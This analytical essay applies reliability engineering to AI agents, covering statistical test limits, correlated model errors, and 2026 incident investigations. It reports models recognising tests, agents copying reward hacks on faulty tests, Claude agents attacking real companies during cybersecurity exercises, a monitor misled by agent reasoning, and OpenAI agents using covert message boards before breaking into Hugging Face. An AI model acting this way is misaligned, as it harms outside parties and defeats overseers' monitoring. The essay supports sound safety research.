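Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out. Its failures look random only because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so a tester has to wait for one that exposes a fault. For a program allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

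Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolation, in which programmers fix each fault they find and project the falling failure rate forward. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

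Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no earlier information should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer is that the probability of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must first run for a billion without failure. A developer's past successes add little confidence unless there are very many. After n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, if a company has released ten models and all were safe, the eleventh has a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe.

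Some software is very reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew the switches were this reliable only because many copies had been in use for a long time.

Regulators therefore stopped asking for a numerical failure rate. The guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method gave a trustworthy figure, and relied on good development practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the source of the safety integrity levels, also notes that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. So the critics' complaint about AI also applies to ordinary software, although its programmers work from a specification and write code that other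 engineers can read.

### Three million runs of an agent

Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding agent causes a serious failure, such as the permanent loss of a customer's data, at most once in a million tasks. By the rule of three, it needs to run three million tasks without such a failure. If each task takes an hour, the company could finish in 3,000 hours, or about four months, by running 1,000 copies at once. In 1993 the cost of testing fault-tolerant systems rarely allowed more than ten copies, but an AI company can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for.

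Checking the results is harder. At five minutes per run, people would need 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work. The company would probably use software instead. If that software missed half of the serious failures, the company would need six million runs that looked clean to support the same claim.

An agent with a serious failure rate of one in a million could still cause ten serious failures a day if it did ten million tasks a day. For agents that configure computer networks, *ANI-Gamut* (2026) sets a looser standard that no more than about one run in 100,000 should damage an existing service, and reports that no current system comes near meeting it. Demonstrating even this standard would take 300,000 runs without any such damage.

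If an agent keeps trying after it fails, the evidence needed also depends on whether it keeps its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers divide the task into stages and start the agent at the beginning of each one. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, these 40 failures support the claim, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

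Once the company updates the model, the three million runs are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the old version. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem about repairs to ordinary programs, where a bad fix can do unlimited damage and only a long period of running without failure can show that it hasn't. A programmer can at least try to confine a fix to one part of the program, but the experiments with insecure code showed that developers can't confine further training in that way.

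The old record still has some value, because a slightly changed model probably behaves much like its predecessor. But nobody has a convincing way to work out how many test runs the company can skip when the change is small. If the company repeats the full test for every version and releases one every two months, it will need twice as many copies to keep up.

### Test tasks and real tasks

We can rely on a failure rate from testing only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another.

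Mechanical engineers can often rely on tests under harsher conditions than they expect in use, because a hook that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Passing a harder test gives no such assurance for software, because a program can handle a complicated input and fail on a simple one that combines two unusual features.

Suppose the coding agent encounters mismatched credentials in one task out of 1,000, and in 1 per cent of those cases it deletes something irreplaceable. This alone causes one serious failure per 100,000 tasks, ten times the company's limit. If the test tasks never include mismatched credentials, the company won't discover the problem in three million runs or any larger number.

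Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in use. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In another, medical models with strong test scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The second study is weaker evidence of a gap, because even a very reliable model would make some mistakes in that many interactions.

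Owners can themselves create a mismatch between testing and use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that owners who follow a rule based on approved runs measure how often an agent fails while a person is reviewing its actions, and then remove the person. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in use than it was in the test. The test doesn't check this assumption.

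### Models that recognise tests

A measured failure rate is also reliable only if the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. In one example, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that a set of odd tasks made no sense and might be a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the research programme LASR Labs, collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. The models' AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest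 model scored higher than its older ones.

These results show only what models can do when asked, but there is some evidence that models also look for tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. According to the card, the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

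But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. If a model does react, the test can understate or overstate the danger. The model may behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it assumes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

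Suppose the coding agent recognises 80 per cent of its test tasks and never causes a serious failure in those. Only 600,000 of the three million clean runs are informative, and the upper limit rises from one failure per million tasks to five. The company could make up for that with more runs if recognition were spread evenly across the tests, but this is unlikely. Staged emergencies tend to look the most artificial, so the agent might recognise nearly all the tests in which it could have done serious harm, in which case more runs of the same kind would hardly help.

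At least one ordinary machine has behaved differently in tests than in normal use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) mentions such "defeat devices" and shows that finite testing can't rule out an attacker who stays inactive until an AI system is approved.

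Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. The excess pollution on the road was therefore deliberate, and investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model can learn to tell test-like text from ordinary work during training, without anyone designing it to do so. It may then be more careful in tests without any aim of deceiving the testers, and the measured failure rate would be lower than the rate in ordinary use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their exhaust on the road, and AI companies can likewise measure failures in real use.

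### Working without a proven rate

Engineers can also design a system so that nobody needs to prove an extremely low failure rate for its software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers may never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs more protection than that, a separate safeguard has to provide it.

The same approach reduces the testing an agent needs. Suppose a permission check stops all but one in 1,000 of the agent's dangerous commands. The company can then meet its limit of one serious failure in a million tasks even if the agent issues such a command once in 1,000 tasks. About 3,000 runs in which the agent issues no dangerous command, and 3,000 tests in which the check stops every dangerous command, replace three million runs, provided that the check isn't especially likely to fail on the commands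 the agent gets wrong.

In a staged release, a company gives the agent to a few users, watches what happens and then admits more. This provides evidence from real tasks rather than artificial tests, although the first users may be more careful than later ones. After n tasks without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n, so the company should expect at most about three failures in the next n tasks. By doubling the total number of tasks at each stage, it could get from 1,000 tasks to more than three million in 12 stages, while limiting the expected harm at each one. But customers suffer the effects of any failures, and a limit of three is too high if even one would be a catastrophe.

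The company also has to notice the failures. Car-rental staff discovered the PocketOS deletion the next morning, but a wrong drug recommendation may never be discovered. If nobody reports such errors, monitoring will show none, whatever the true rate.

Some engineers present a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. For the coding agent, the company might argue that narrow tokens prevent most deletions, that it has tested the backups, and that the first 100,000 real tasks caused no permanent loss. Critics can then challenge a specific claim, which is difficult with a single number. But Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence raises justified confidence only modestly, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to check, before release, a developer's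 judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Comparing predictions with use

A test could settle the disagreement, at least for common kinds of failure. Before each release, developers would publish a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of a specific failure, such as deleting live data without a request. An outside body would then count those failures in use. If the predictions were sound, no more than about one limit in 20 should be too low. If five out of 20 were too low, the critics would have a strong case, because sound limits would miss that often only about once in 400 trials. The outcome isn't obvious, since Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial experience in which later use confirmed predictions from software tests.

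If too many predictions proved wrong, researchers could replay a sample of the real tasks in the test environment. If the model failed as often in the replay as in use, that would suggest that the original test tasks were unrepresentative. A much lower failure rate in the replay would suggest that the model behaved differently under test, or that the replay left out something important.

An agent that did ten million tasks a day would provide enough evidence in one day to check whether it stayed within a limit of one failure per million tasks, if people noticed the failures. If a developer expects a disaster once in a century, no service record could confirm that estimate in time to be useful.

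## Do failures stay separate or spread?

A permission check can reduce the number of test runs a company needs by millions, but only if the check doesn't tend to fail on the same commands that the agent gets wrong. Every calculation that multiplies failure rates depends on a condition like this. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts or safeguards fail together for the same reason. For example, one fitter may wrongly adjust both guards of a press on the same afternoon. At Three Mile Island, workers closed both backup lines for the same test.

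### Two guards with a shared weakness

With independent guards, the press injured somebody 10⁻⁵ times a year. Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each guard's failures disables both guards at once and the rest occur independently. If each guard fails with probability p when a hand enters, both fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

For p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, this is

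0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

At ten entries a year, the press therefore causes about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ injuries a year, about fifty times as many as it would if the guards failed independently. A company with 1,000 presses would expect about one injury every two years instead of one a century.

Almost all of that comes from the first term, so a third guard with the same weakness would lower the rate only from 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. However many such guards the company adds, they can't make the press more than 20 times (1/β) safer than a single guard does. Finding and removing the shared cause would lower the rate far more than adding another of these guards.

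Five per cent may be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of β between 11 and 20 per cent for valves, gas detectors and similar safety equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7. The installations differed a lot, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment. The figures describe devices of the same type, such as two shutdown valves. A light curtain and a mechanical barrier have less in common, so they should share fewer failures.

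### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently and could vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, reports a test of this idea. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

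Of the programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. The published statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities shared the same faults. In one case, the task was to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, and this is enough to make people who never talk to each other fail together. Suppose each of two programs fails on one input in 1,000, but only among the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each fails one time in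 ten. The probability that both fail is

0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴,

a hundred times what we get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

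Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But about two thirds of the groups never failed, so the remaining third must have failed on an average of about 416 inputs. Voting eliminated mistakes made by a single program, including those of one that failed 10,469 times, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

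### Language models with the same blind spots

Averaging many answers from one model reduces its erratic errors but leaves its consistent ones. A different model might correct those if its own consistent errors were different. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that their errors overlapped a great deal. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the three wrong options. On another set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

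Some of this agreement reflects the questions rather than the models, because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure.

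Recent models show it too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

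n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

This number measures how much noise combining the judges removes, not how often their majority is right, but a company still overestimates its evidence if it counts agreement among three such models as three separate opinions. Adjusting for how hard each comparison was for weaker models barely changed the correlation, so that kind of difficulty probably doesn't fully explain it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points to overlapping training data, shared base models and common tests, and says a vendor's name is weak evidence that a model is independent of others.

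A majority vote among models can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often chose the same wrong answer.

If every model gets a problem wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in one test missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. The overlap in errors between pairs of models would have predicted only about seven. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look like an error that every model shares. Still, the result shows that comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they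 all fail together.

Different organisations usually make different mistakes, and shared errors also weaken the unplanned protection this provides. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error.

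### One model checking another

Companies often have a second model review the first one's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how often the reviewer accepts the first model's actual errors, because a reviewer with high overall accuracy can still accept a large share of them. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 10,000 tasks wrong. The reviewer correctly approves all the good work, but it also approves 60 of the 100 mistakes because it would have made them itself. Its overall accuracy is 99.4 per cent, even though it misses most of the errors.

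AI judges do seem to be lenient in this way. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, since a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that an AI model had generated. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Using a smaller, cheaper model from another company was no better than having the original model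 review its own work. In a much smaller test, reported in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from different companies missed different defects and together found all five that had been planted. Five defects are too few to outweigh the larger studies, but the result suggests that how much models' mistakes overlap varies with the task.

### Cascades in machines

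In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts directly, whereas in a cascade each failure helps cause the next. When a power line goes out of service, its load shifts almost immediately to other lines, and the devices that protect those lines from overload may disconnect them too. On 14 August 2003, a cascade of this kind that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and into Canada and cut power to 50 million people (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*).

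The trouble built up slowly at first. The alarm system at the utility FirstEnergy failed at about 14:14, according to BTW Media's summary of the official investigation. The company lost its first major line to a tree at 15:05, and another hour passed before the cascade became uncontrollable. FirstEnergy could have prevented the cascade by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the investigators' final report, as covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But the company didn't recognise how bad the situation was.

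Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further failures each one causes. Call the average r. If r is below one and stays the same, a single failure leads on average to

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

failures in all, counting itself. That makes 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is above one, failures can multiply until something stops them. On a lightly loaded grid, losing one line hardly matters, but r rises as the remaining lines fill up.

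Computer programs can set off a cascade without any physical load. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a fund's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs began buying and reselling the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume. The fund's program, following its rule exactly, then sold faster to keep to 9 per cent.

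### Agents that copy a cheat

Agents can also pass on a way of failing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

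Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Its agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check usually labelled each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. The table gives results from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
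|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. None of the code had a label. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. In the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

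The label matters because it suggests that cheating is allowed. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But agents could also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied a cheat even when it had been rejected.

Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, although a planted agent cheated there as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't measure how often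 such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

### What imitation adds

The blackout, the crash and the cheating networks all involved tight coupling. Engineers know how to loosen it by using fewer connections, adding delays, or creating places where people can cut one part off from the rest.

Imitation is harder to fit into the machine analogy. A power line doesn't learn to fail from an overloaded neighbour, and the overloaded line generally works again once the load is gone. An agent that has seen a cheat can use the method elsewhere. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. The method can also spread between companies that share no equipment, through public code or anything else their agents read. A circuit breaker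 protects the rest of the grid by isolating a short circuit, but rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading, because other agents can copy it for as long as they can read it.

Unlike power lines, agents can warn each other, and this can contain a failure. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. In this respect, the agents are more like a factory's workers than its machines. Press operators learn from one another that tying down a button saves time, but they also warn one another about a guard that sticks. Safety engineers have long had to deal with bad habits that spread among people, so imitation among agents still fits the analogy if it covers the whole workplace.

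### What independence costs

Using different models is the most obvious way to make failures more independent. N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026), and AI has made extra versions much cheaper. But the benefit is limited. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain possible if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

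Adding weaker models gives more independence but can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, and the eleven were equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may work better than using one from a different company. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says a reviewer adds most when it reads evidence that the agent did not use. If an agent wrongly reports that a backup exists, a reviewer that reads only that report will repeat the mistake, whichever company trained it. A reviewer that checks the backup service directly can catch the mistake, but it needs access to another system and has to wait for the answer. A fixed rule in ordinary software is less likely to share a language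 model's blind spots, but it can enforce only limits that somebody has written down.

To stop cheats from spreading, Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which somebody has to write and keep secret. A company can also give each new problem to a fresh agent. Among fresh agents that saw only their predecessor's notes, 39 per cent cheated after an accepted cheat, close to the 32 per cent after an empty record. But a fresh agent loses any useful experience that was not in the notes. Complete isolation would prevent copying, but then agents couldn't build on each other's work, which is usually the reason for having a team.

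Cutting off part of a system to save the rest also has drawbacks. Disconnecting part of Cleveland would have meant deliberately blacking out some customers. After the flash crash, exchanges had to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Such a halt stops even people with good reasons to trade. A company could pause a whole team of agents when rule-breaking suddenly increases, but this would delay the honest agents' work.

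Proving that a reviewer is independent enough may take the most work. By the rule of three, a company that wants to show that its reviewer misses at most 1 per cent of the agent's errors must find 300 real errors and see the reviewer catch every one. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 tasks, people or some trusted method would have to check about 300,000 tasks to find them. Planting errors takes much less work, but a reviewer that catches planted errors may still miss the kinds of error it would make itself.

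## What investigated AI incidents show about causes

Planted errors reveal only the failures that somebody thought to plant. Real incidents include the rest, but investigators have to work out the causes afterwards, and a first diagnosis can be wrong, as it was for the power press in Omaha. Two groups of incidents from 2026 have unusually full records because the AI companies where they happened had kept the agents' commands and written reasoning. In both groups, agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

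### Anthropic's two diagnoses

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, breaking into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model also attacked outsiders, but it stopped when it recognised its target was real.

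Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results. Anthropic had told the models that they were sealed off, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 didn't quite fit this account, since it recognised in all four of its runs that the company involved was real and carried on. But the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models would behave better. As with a press that is missing a guard, the main remedies were engineering ones: checking the connections, stating which systems are in scope and watching the logs.

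By September, Anthropic had revised its assessment to include biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The most important new evidence came from replays, in which researchers stopped the Mythos 5 run at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. If the model had attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation, clearer evidence that its targets were real should have stopped it. When researchers added such evidence shortly before the model committed to publishing the software, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of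 replays, about as often as without the evidence. Only a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet made it abandon the planned upload every time. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

Other experiments suggest how the model maintained its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this about only 1 per cent, and had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because nobody had asked the model the question during the run and it didn't address it for about a quarter of the results.

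The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder to stay within the named systems came immediately before its next step. If it had taken three more steps after the reminder, the figure fell to 40 per cent. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction. The LessWrong contributor expected similar lapses to explain most failures on long tasks, but Mythos 5 hadn't forgotten a limit, because its original instructions never said which systems were in scope.

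Opus 4.7 did similar harm for a different reason. It wrongly inferred from the shared name, and from being able to reach the site, that it had permission. It had already identified its target as real, so stronger evidence of this made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the target from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

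The replays also weakened July's most hopeful finding, that the research model had backed off after recognising a real company. When researchers restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of attempts, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. However, when they gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding that its original target was gone. Such an exit might have prevented the harm in a fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outsider's system.

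By the test used so far, the harm Mythos 5 did was an accident. The model went ahead about as often when researchers made the targets look fake, so it was not seeking a real victim. It resembles the driver who hits a cyclist because he didn't bother to look. The July and September diagnoses are therefore compatible, because one identifies the missing barrier and the other explains why the model kept going without it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended.

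The replays start from a run that has already gone wrong. To see how often models would go wrong when starting from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

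The company is cautious about these rates. The program that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed exercise would probably produce lower figures. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits arise in ordinary use. The models also took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the setting, or at least the people in it, was fake. Repeating the exercise wouldn't settle these doubts, because with 150 runs chance would typically move a rate of 80 per cent by only about 6 percentage points either way. The main uncertainty is whether the exercise resembles anything outside the laboratory.

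Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It also found a weakness in one of its monitors, a model that reads records afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50 per cent once researchers removed the model's written reasoning. That reasoning had led the monitor, like the agent, to treat everything as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, because one false account disabled both the agent's caution and the safeguard that should have compensated for its loss.

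### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the other case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May. The agents were supposed to work separately and, in many of the tasks, without the internet. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them left a note on a shared internal service asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May the service had become an improvised message board. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

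OpenAI's technical report describes a second missed chance. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the service down. Responders opened a security incident the next day, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders in charge did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant, although other staff had seen it in use. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. A day later agents had a new board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Similarly, the people who repaired the Omaha press had dealt with the visible fault, so it went back to work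 with a new timer.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible but generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

The test itself, ExploitGym, gave agents a reason to look for help. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden text. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

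(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of this difference is expected, because an agent that solves its task needs no further help. A task that no model has solved may just be very hard, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of their target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It found that complicated cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded these behaviours. For example, one agent earned a high score by copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate.

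### What the agents were after

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

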